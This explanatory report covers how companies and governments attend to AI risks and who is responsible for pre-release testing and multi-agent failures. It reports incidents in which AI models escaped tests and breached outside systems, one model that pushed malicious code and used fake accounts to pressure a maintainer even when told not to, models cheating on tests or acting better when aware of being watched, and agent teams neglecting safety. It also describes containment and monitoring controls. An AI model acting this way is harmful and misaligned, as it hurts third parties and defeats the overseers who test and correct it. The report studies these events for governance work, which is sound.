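| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0 | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 52% | 16 | 91 | 25 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35 | Unclear | Unclear |
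| Power centralization | 50% | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41 | 87 | 37 |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 34% | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Ranking the 23 risks by federal mentions and comparing that order with the experts' severity ranking gives a rho of about 0.25. Hung and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels for cyberattacks and fraud, but rho is about the same with either labeling. Federal attention may therefore follow severity slightly better than companies' attention does, although with only 23 risks, 0.25 is not clearly different from zero.

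The contrast between companies and federal documents is sharpest for competitive dynamics. No company in the top 100 acknowledged it, but 37% of federal documents mention it. Part of the gap may come from the coding. A document was supposed to count only if it treated the AI race as a risk, but a bill about staying ahead of China could easily be counted by mistake. Only 16% of the documents that mention competitive dynamics describe measures against it.

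Of the risks mentioned at all, multi-agent risks had the thinnest coverage. Nine documents mention them and one describes measures, so a second detailed document would have doubled the depth figure. Hung and colleagues treat this as a serious gap, partly because experts considered several sectors highly vulnerable. The experts ranked multi-agent risks only 21st out of 23 by severity, however, so neglecting them may be a mistake, but it does not mean ignoring the risks this panel rated most severe. Misalignment ranked 14th and also gets less attention than its rank would suggest, though not dramatically less.

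The main comparison in the federal study is between sectors, not risks. For each risk and sector, Hung and colleagues converted the experts' vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents about the risk that also mention the sector. If experts give a sector the top rating for a risk and 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The two quantities measure different things, so the size of a gap means little by itself, but the gaps can be used to rank sectors.

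The gap between experts' ratings and the documents' coverage was largest for finance and insurance. Experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mentioned it. Public administration had one of the smallest gaps, and more than half of the documents on every group mentioned it. The federal government writes a great deal about its own use of AI, perhaps because it can give its agencies orders without passing a law.

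A more ordinary explanation for finance is that banks already have regulators and extensive rules. The study's archive, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as the Sherman Act of 1890. That act is one of the main federal tools against concentrated market power, so the low count for power centralization could be badly misleading. Existing law is a weaker explanation for multi-agent risks, because it is harder to name a general federal law that deals with several well-behaved agents producing a bad result together.

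The counts have other weaknesses. A bill that never passed counts as much as an executive order, so the counts measure what officials and legislators wrote about rather than what they did. Researchers compared the language model's judgments with those of human readers on only six documents before using it on the whole archive. The period also begins in 2020, when few people in government had reason to think about AI agents.

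### What state committees worry about

When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues researched *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of the committees had published reports. The reports are useful because they record officials' thinking before a law exists, while a statute shows only the ideas that made it into law.

The researchers scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. With 18 reports, each area could score up to 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services got 30 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. In agriculture, the reports named several benefits but no risks.

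Migineishvili and colleagues then compared how often each risk is mentioned in the committees' reports and in research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computers. The two were close on the most familiar subjects. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports and 70% of the research documents, and misinformation in 44% and 46%. The reports gave little sustained attention to some other risks that are prominent in the research, such as AI devaluing human creative work. Across all the risks, the reports and the research differed more than chance would easily explain (chi-squared test, p = 0.015).

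That p-value is probably too low, because the test assumes independent observations. One report can mention a dozen risks, and a committee that raises bias is also likely to raise unequal performance. The comparison is also lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. For the research side, they used the documents behind the AI Risk Repository, and Slattery's group chose those documents because they classify AI risks. A committee whose task includes finding uses for AI will naturally mention fewer risks. The repository is also only a stand-in for human-computer interaction research, since it draws on neighbouring fields such as AI ethics and technology governance.

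This study comes closest to measuring mandates. The researchers recorded the stated purposes of 18 committees: 15 wanted responsible governance, 11 economic growth, and 10 better government services. These data could provide only a weak test of whether committees set up for growth named fewer risks. The sample is very small, the purposes overlap heavily, and the researchers took the purposes from the same reports as the risks, not from the laws and executive orders that created the committees.

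### Could mandates explain the mismatch?

An organization should consider both how severe a risk is and whether it can do anything about it. A supermarket chain, for example, can do little about bioweapons. The expert panel did not say how easy each risk would be to reduce, so attention that doesn't follow severity isn't necessarily misplaced. But this doesn't excuse the 13 general-purpose developers. The experts' definition of responsibility included having the skills and resources to address a risk, and by that standard the developers had at least as much reason to discuss misalignment as discrimination.

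Mandates could explain the developers' silence on misalignment, since a company that discriminates must answer to customers, employees and courts. But discrimination also has a much longer history of legislation, much better-settled measures and a much more familiar vocabulary than misalignment, so corporate lawyers may simply find it easier to write about. None of the four studies can separate these explanations, because none measured mandates independently of what the organizations wrote.

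If mandates were the main cause of neglect, organizations with different mandates should neglect different risks. This happened with competitive dynamics, which federal officials often wrote about and the largest companies never did. But both groups wrote very little about misalignment and multi-agent risks, despite their quite different mandates. It seems more likely that these risks are new and technical, and were often hard to demonstrate before 2026, than that two unrelated mandates happened to exclude the same things. Alternatively, nearly all mandates may share some requirement, such as an identifiable victim, that these risks don't meet.

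The studies also total attention at one time or over a whole period, so unlike Golub and colleagues' word counts for one Federal Reserve committee, they can't show how attention changed from year to year.

A better test would compare organizations that acquire a new duty with similar ones that don't. Climate reporting offers a precedent. When the UK required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research by Benedikt Downar and colleagues that Saeri and colleagues cite. A rule requiring only some large companies to report on a fixed list of AI risks would allow the same kind of comparison. Researchers would have to look at budgets, staff time or the tests that companies run, because the rule would change what companies write even if it didn't change what they notice.

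## Why can a risk that many bodies see still belong to none of them?

Many US federal documents mention the race to build AI, so plenty of officials have evidently noticed the problem, but few of the documents describe measures against it. One reason for so little action may be that so many bodies are in a position to act.

In 2003, Buzbee made this argument about regulation in general. Political and legal writers often assumed that governments regulate too much, and he wanted to explain why regulators and legislators also neglect harms that nearly everybody recognizes. A "regulatory commons", as he called it, arises when several regulators could deal with a harm, none is clearly in charge, and their jurisdictions don't match the harm's causes and effects.

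Urban sprawl, the spread of low-density suburbs into the countryside, is one of his examples. In the United States, towns decide what people may build, states plan most main roads, and the federal government helps pay for highways and sets air quality standards. The traffic and smog cross town boundaries. Frustrated residents may complain to the mayor, the state or their member of Congress, so each office hears only part of the discontent and underestimates it.

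A mayor who restricts building loses tax revenue and angers landowners. Developers may move to the next town, which the mayor does not control, in which case the restriction achieves little. Several other offices can claim credit if the region's air improves, and voters are unlikely to blame this mayor in particular if it doesn't. Buzbee adds that officials are especially reluctant to change the status quo when a harm is spread out and responsibility for it is divided.

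A risk can go unaddressed even if every regulator is conscientious. Suppose 1,000 people complain about the same fault in an AI product, and their complaints are split equally among five regulators, each of which opens an inquiry once it has 300. A single regulator receiving all the complaints would have opened an inquiry after the first 300, but each of the five has only 200 and does nothing. They could solve this by pooling their complaints, but that would not change who bears the burden of acting or who gets the credit.

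Buzbee named the problem after the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture let too many animals graze on it. In his version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate. The analogy is a little strained because regulators neglect this resource rather than overuse it.

A mismatch between jurisdiction and harm can also cause neglect even when few regulators are involved. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, note that under the US Clean Water Act, states have weak incentives to control pollution that flows out of them. This may be true even when there is only one state upstream and everybody knows which it is. A country that hosts an AI company whose customers are mostly abroad is in a similar position, and adding or removing regulators there would not change that.

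### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised a game that isolates the part of the problem that comes from the number of bodies involved. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985), one volunteer is enough to provide something that everyone in a group wants, but anyone who volunteers ends up worse off than those who don't. If everyone leaves it to somebody else, the whole group goes without. Psychologists had described the same pattern among bystanders at emergencies and called it diffusion of responsibility.

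Suppose N regulators each gain b if at least one of them acts, and any that acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same moment, without consulting one another. A regulator that acts gets b − c for certain. A regulator that waits gets b if any of the others acts, and nothing otherwise. If each of the others stays out with probability q, all N − 1 of them stay out with probability q^(N−1), so waiting is worth:

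b(1 − q^(N−1))

In the symmetric equilibrium, every regulator acts with the same probability and none can do better by changing its own. That requires acting and waiting to be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N regulators stay out with probability q^N:

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs half of what each regulator gains from it, so that c/b = 0.5, the results are as follows.

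| Number of regulators | Chance that a particular one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A lone regulator always acts, because it gains more than it loses by doing so. Adding a second regulator causes most of the rise in the chance that nobody acts, and that chance never exceeds 50%, however many more join.

Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, shows that this outcome is poor for the players because each gets b − c on average, the same as it would have got by doing the job alone. With b = 10 and c = 5, ten regulators get 5 each, or 50 in total. If they had named one regulator in advance to do the job, that one would still get 5 and the other nine would get 10 each, for a total of 95. No regulator would be worse off on average, but each would prefer that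 another be named. Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually cannot reach an outcome with exactly one volunteer unless they coordinate.

Experiments support only half of the theory. According to *Let George Do It*, the economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that larger groups are less likely to provide even a minimal amount of something that benefits all their members. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of various sizes in a laboratory. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were more likely than small ones to have at least one volunteer.

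Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding some randomness to their model of people's choices. Even a small amount can have a large effect in a large group. If each of ten players volunteered 15% of the time instead of 7%, the chance of having no volunteer would fall from 46% to about 20%, which is lower than the 25% for two players. Among regulators, the randomness might come from an official who happens to care about the subject. It would help less if all ten regulators took guidance from the same ministers and lawyers, because they would then tend to hold back at the same time.

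### Where the game departs from real agencies

Real agencies talk to each other, as the UK's four digital regulators do through a shared forum, and a regulator that sees nobody acting this year can step in next year. If five regulators simply replayed the game every year, the chance that none had acted after three years would be only about 7%. The real figure would probably be higher, because knowing there will be another round gives each regulator a reason to wait.

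Agencies are also unequal. If one already has the staff and the legal powers, the others can reasonably expect it to go first, and it knows they expect this. Governments, unlike anyone in the game, can also order an agency to act and give it money to do so, as British ministers did when they set up a team on criminal misuse in the AI Security Institute.

These differences all make neglect less likely than the formula implies, but two others make it more likely. First, one volunteer is enough in the game, while a real problem may need several. If five regulators must all act, and each does so independently with a probability of 90%, they succeed only 59% of the time. Second, each player in the game gains more by volunteering than it gives up. An agency's own gain from preventing a harm, in reputation or budget, may be tiny compared with the public's. If that gain is smaller than what the agency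 gives up by acting, it will do nothing even when it has the field to itself, so its inaction is not a commons problem.

### Agencies that want the job

A well-established argument supports the opposite prediction. Economists such as William Niskanen have modelled government agencies as trying to enlarge their budgets. On that view, a new and popular subject such as AI should attract too many regulators, and they should fight over it.

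The political scientist James Q. Wilson had a more qualified view, which Busuioc draws on in *Friend or Foe?* Agencies look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight rivals that take on theirs, but they avoid new tasks that are very different from their core mission. Busuioc ties this to reputation. An agency needs its audiences to believe that it does something useful that no other body does, and does it well. A complicated task outside its usual work would do little for that reputation and has a good chance of ending in visible failure.

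Busuioc's evidence comes from two European Union agencies that depend on national authorities for cooperation. Europol deals with serious cross-border crime and Frontex with the EU's external borders. Both work on subjects that are sensitive for governments, and in many countries the same national authority handles both policing and borders. Yet national police forces were very reluctant to work with Europol, while border authorities supported Frontex. Drawing on documents and interviews, Busuioc argues that cooperating with Europol made police forces less distinctive, whereas Frontex helped border authorities do their job better without competing with them.

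This comparison covers only two agencies, and it concerns whether authorities share work, not whether they take up neglected problems. Still, it suggests that agencies that seek turf can leave a gap. Police forces that guard their cases closely may each hold part of the evidence about a criminal network while nobody can see the whole network.

With a small change, the volunteer's dilemma accommodates both predictions. Suppose a regulator that acts also earns credit, which reduces its net cost of acting. With b = 10, c = 5 and five regulators, nobody acts 42% of the time if there is no credit. Credit worth 3 lowers the net cost to 2, and the chance that nobody acts falls to 13%. Credit worth 6 exceeds the cost of acting, so each regulator acts whatever the others do, and the five get in each other's way. If acting instead risks blame, which the regulator counts as an extra cost of 3, the chance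 that nobody acts rises to 76%.

The conditions that separate neglect from competition are therefore fairly ordinary ones.

| Condition | Agencies hold back | Agencies compete |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Spread across many bodies, or for a harm that never happened | Goes visibly to whoever acts |
| Budget | Existing staff must do the work | New money comes with the task |
| Legal authority | Doubtful, so a court may overturn the action | Already clear in existing law |
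| Blame | Falls on those who act and fail | Falls on a known body that fails to act |

The American states' lawsuits against OpenAI meet most of the conditions for competition. An attorney general who sues over harm to teenagers represents sympathetic victims, can use a consumer protection law already in force, may collect penalties and gets a good deal of publicity.

Britain's CMA came closer to holding back when it left AI safety to other bodies in its 2023 review. Testing models for dangerous behaviour was far from its usual work, it had no obvious authority to do so, and few people would have blamed a competition regulator for an AI accident. The decision is consistent with both Buzbee and Wilson, since Wilson would also expect an agency to avoid a task so far from its mission.

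How agencies act after a crisis doesn't separate the two theories either. Buzbee expects long neglect, with occasional bursts of strict regulation when some event convinces the public that there is a crisis. But a crisis also makes credit more visible, so an agency seeking turf would act then too. The theories differ most about quiet periods, when a problem is well known, several agencies could take it on, and nothing has gone badly wrong yet. Neglected harms illustrate Buzbee's argument well, but they can't show how often shared jurisdiction leads to neglect. To measure that, researchers would also have to count the shared problems that some agency quietly dealt with.

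### Telling a gap from an untidy overlap

It helps to describe one specific failure and list which bodies have the duty, the information and the power to act on that risk. The list shows whether any single body has all three.

Suppose a developer updates a model that British banks and clinics use in their AI agents, and the update makes the agents slightly more likely to conceal their own mistakes.

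| Body | Duty | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulator | To protect bank customers | Cases at banks | Over banks |
| Health regulator | To protect patients | Cases at clinics | Over clinics |
| AI Security Institute | To test and advise | Good, if the developer gives it access | None over the developer |
| Developer | Mainly to its own customers, by contract | Good | Can retrain the model |

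In Britain, no public body can both trace the fault to the update and make the developer correct it. An official who read only down the table's columns might miss this gap, because somebody has a duty, somebody has the information and somebody has the power. The developer can trace and correct the fault, but may not have to answer to the patients and bank customers it affects. In the EU, the same failure might belong to the European Commission, which can demand access to a model and restrict it if it treats the fault as a systemic risk.

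Whether a risk belongs to any body depends on how one describes the failure. The financial regulator owns the narrower risk that a bank's agent misleads the bank's customers, because it can make the bank stop using the agent. The description should therefore match the level at which a remedy would work, which here is the model.

Suppose a bank's AI agent leaks customers' account details. The financial regulator and the data protection regulator (the ICO) could each investigate and punish the bank. The bank may have to answer the same questions twice, and the two regulators may disagree about who goes first. But because their responsibilities overlap, Parliament at least knows whom to question if both neglect the leak.

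Before removing an overlap like this, a government should consider what the second regulator contributes. If each regulator independently catches a given leak 70% of the time, both miss it only 9% of the time, compared with 30% for one alone. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40%, both miss 36%, and the public would be better off with one. Two regulators do better than one only if each still catches more than about 45% of leaks.

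## Who is responsible for what AI systems do before release?

If a bank uses an AI agent that leaks customers' records, a financial regulator can investigate. Most product, consumer and human rights rules similarly start to apply when a company puts something on the market or when somebody feels its effects. But developers train, test and use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often for months.

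Similarly, car makers can try almost anything with a prototype on their own test track, but need permission to drive it on a public road. An AI model on a company's server can reach the public internet through a single misconfigured connection, and in 2026 several did.

### What the exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

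Lawyers disagree about whether that last limit covers a model that escapes its test environment. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on its patients would fit. If an agent accidentally leaves a simulated network, the company could argue that the exemption still applies because nobody was trying the agent out in the real world. The Commission could reply that the exemption protects research, which doesn't include breaking into a stranger's server.

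*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the EU AI Act "product legislation" and saw no clear consensus on how the European Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. In the same article, the Commission said that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

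The Act's text partly supports each side. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models, so they have this duty. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong if the escaped model was already on sale, but weaker if it was an unreleased successor. A company that trained a model and never released it might have no duties under this part of the Act.

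The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit on the exemption is broader than the EU's because it depends on what a test could do, not on what the testers intended. A test that gives a capable hacking agent access to the internet would probably fall outside the exemption. However, the convention binds states, which have some freedom in how they deal with private companies and need not apply it to work that protects national security. A government could easily claim that testing a model's hacking ability protects national security.

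### Agents that left the test

According to Soares, OpenAI's models got out of a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not filed a report the AI Act required, so the Commission evidently thinks the Act covers at least some testing accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models.

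Anthropic had found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test, and the model had been told that it had no internet access.

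In late July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. They had deliberately given the models internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Between July 25 and 28, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

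In 10 of the 122 test runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Staff had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents went beyond the rules in some correctly configured runs too.

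On October 23 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why this had happened. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. As they added more, the model more often answered correctly, in response to a separate question, that an attack would harm someone. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

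The replays suggest that the model's training was partly at fault for its conduct, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the model had instead made an honest mistake about a confusing test, most of the fault would lie with the people who set up the test.

The two organizations disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributed the improvement to either better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this awareness might explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays. If they are right, good behavior in tests before release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

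### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents partly by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it tightened controls on its research systems. It announced these steps on August 18, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

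A month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls the company now uses. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

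Stopping agents quickly helps only once somebody has noticed a problem. In the UK test, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun up to three days earlier. Monitoring the agents as they worked might have caught those actions days sooner, while cutting the hour to 35 seconds would have made little difference.

### The Commission asks questions

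By October the European Commission had used its new powers, in force since August 2, to ask developers of the most advanced models how they secure the models, let outsiders evaluate them and monitor their use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

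On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarized the report and quoted a spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far only requested information.

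That would be a way around the dispute over the exemption. The Commission would only have to show that a company with models on the market had neglected risks from developing them, not that an escape counts as real-world testing. The companies could still argue that the unreleased models were exempt, or that the breaches happened before the Commission could impose fines. If they challenged a fine, the EU's courts would have to decide how far the Act reaches.

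The Commission may also lack the staff to examine the evidence. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Anthropic's wider search alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

### Who owned the July test?

The UK test is a good case for the four ownership questions because both organizations have published so much about it.

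The maintainer noticed the malicious code, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. That team was using general security monitoring, since nobody had built monitoring for this evaluation. Anthropic seems to have had no way to see the behaviour as it happened.

Measurement required both organizations. AISI had the original transcripts and could replay the incident with several companies' models. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish whether Anthropic's alignment training had failed to carry over to long, difficult tasks, because they would have needed detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

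The institute ended its own tests, but it could not make Anthropic change the model or submit the next version, Mythos 5.1, for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This may not have been a reaction to the August report. The model went only to organizations in the US, and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. The institute's researchers had access by October, because they included Mythos 5.1 in their replays.

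Accountability for the test is the least satisfactory part of this case. AISI explained itself within a week, notified people the agents had contacted and listed its own mistakes. It belongs to a government department, so Parliament can question ministers about it. It also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to review the incident. But the maintainer had no contract with AISI or Anthropic, and a failed attack leaves little financial loss to sue over. Britain's main computer crime law applies to people who knowingly seek unauthorized access, which nobody at either organization seems to have intended.

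No single body could do all four things, even though the test involved one of the best-informed safety organizations in the world. AISI's staff had the expertise to foresee the problem. On July 21, four days before the agents' first unsanctioned actions, they had published their findings about models cheating on hacking tests. Cheating is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a warning that models might not respect a task's limits. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

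The institute's mandate may have contributed to this, since its job was to find dangers in other organizations' models and its staff had less reason to treat their own test as a source of danger. But AISI noted that permissive settings like these were common across the industry, and companies with very different mandates had similar accidents. Shared habits among evaluators explain that better than the mandate does. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

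### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. It can last longer than a test and give the model access to more valuable systems. Suppose a company uses an unreleased agent to write code for training the next model, and the agent weakens a safety check because it slows the work down. No customer has bought anything and no outsider has been harmed, but the faulty check may affect every later model.

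AISI has begun to study this kind of case. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. Simulations like these don't require access to the company's real systems, but they can't show what its agents have actually done on those systems.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest legal rule on how developers use their own models internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to a state office. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

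| Practice | Status for a large developer |
|---|---|
| Publish how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Required in California |
| Send officials summaries of its assessments of that risk | Required in California, normally every three months |
| Assess systemic risks from developing models | Required in the EU, but lawyers dispute how far this covers unreleased models |
| Let outsiders read transcripts after an incident | Mostly voluntary, though the Commission can demand information |
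| Keep models off the internet during training | Voluntary |
| Pause training after an incident | Usually voluntary |

California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the July test probably would not have qualified. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in the test. The rest covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5 deceived an outsider rather than its developer.

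Companies do some things that no law requires. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts of its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. It can presumably drop those more easily than the practices that California and the EU require. Six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors as part of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

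### The case for leaving research exempt

Most AI research endangers nobody. If university students had to meet the same requirements to train a small model as companies do to sell a product, much useful work would never start. Developers also can't fully describe a model's risks before they have trained and tested it, so a regulator that demanded a complete assessment before allowing the research would be demanding information that only the research can provide.

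Safety researchers have a particular claim to legal freedom because their work often involves provoking bad behaviour. AISI switched off the filters to learn what the models could do. If the law had made such tests too risky for the institute's lawyers to approve, Mythos 5 would still have had the same tendency, but fewer people would have known about it.

Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because staff discovered that their first search was incomplete. A company that expected a fine for each new discovery would have a reason to stop after the first search. Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by protecting some people who report their own mistakes, but this works partly because airlines must report serious accidents anyway.

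These are good reasons to protect research from rules written for products, but weaker reasons to exempt a test that can reach strangers. The maintainer had not agreed to join the experiment and got none of its benefits. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that he wanted clearer rules with real penalties for irresponsible companies, not a ban on research. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixed the safety problems.

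Lawmakers could limit the exemption to tests that cannot affect outside systems. AISI would then have needed to justify its internet connection. The rule would be harder to apply to Anthropic's four incidents, because its models were supposed to be offline and the people running the tests could have claimed the exemption in good faith. To cover such cases, the rule would have to require researchers to check that a test is sealed.

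## Who is responsible for failures that no single AI system causes?

When Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a stranger's project, investigators could identify the model and study what had gone wrong. Sometimes there is no such model to study. A group of agents can cause harm even though each behaves acceptably on its own. Many services can fail on the same day because they run on the same model. People can slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work.

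### Agents that go wrong together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main types of multi-agent risk. It was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. For example, two ordering agents at one hospital might each assume the other has reordered a drug. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when agents for several hospitals hoard the drug. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want, as when pricing agents fix prices, which worries competition regulators.

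Hoarding doesn't require a fault in any agent. Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 doses a week, or 1,000 in total, and their supplier can make 1,200. Each hospital's agent has instructions never to run out, so it orders 30% extra. The orders come to 1,300, which the supplier can't fill, and every agent responds to the shortfall by ordering more the next week.

Aligning each agent more closely with its own hospital would not help. Hammond and colleagues pointed out that agents can still conflict when they faithfully serve owners with different interests. They also warned that developers were building and testing AI systems "in isolation", even though those systems would soon interact.

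### A team that missed sepsis

A recent experiment shows how much such testing can miss. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a lone agent and, separately, a team of nine agents running on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one agent managed the project, splitting the work into eight modules and giving one to each of eight coders. The coders shared their files but could not message one another.

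Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it picked out exactly 27 of the right patients, the average cost would be:

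(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was on average 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents' programs did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

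The transcripts suggest a reason for the gap. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams less often ran the finished program on patient data, discovered that it was missing cases, or tried to fix it when they did. Each coder had a module to finish, and none was assigned the safety of the whole program. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across all the models from 24 points to 4.

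An adjustment like that can't prove what caused the gap, but a further test supports the same explanation. In some teams, the project manager wrote the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anybody's module. Those teams did about as well as the lone agents. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

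A safety institute that tested the model alone on this job would have had little reason to worry. It also couldn't subtract a fixed margin for teamwork, because the margin changes with the job. When the job was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers also train models to stay within an assigned task, the habit that caused the damage, and in most tests it would count as good behaviour.

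The researchers studied only Anthropic's models and gave them goals that no program could meet all at once, which real customers don't always do. On the news task, the missing checks explained much less of the gap. But the result fits an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote business proposals for ethically difficult clients. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped e-mailing them and continued the work. The teams' proposals were better for business than those of individual agents but further from Anthropic's published principles, and most of that gap remained after the researchers removed every refusal.

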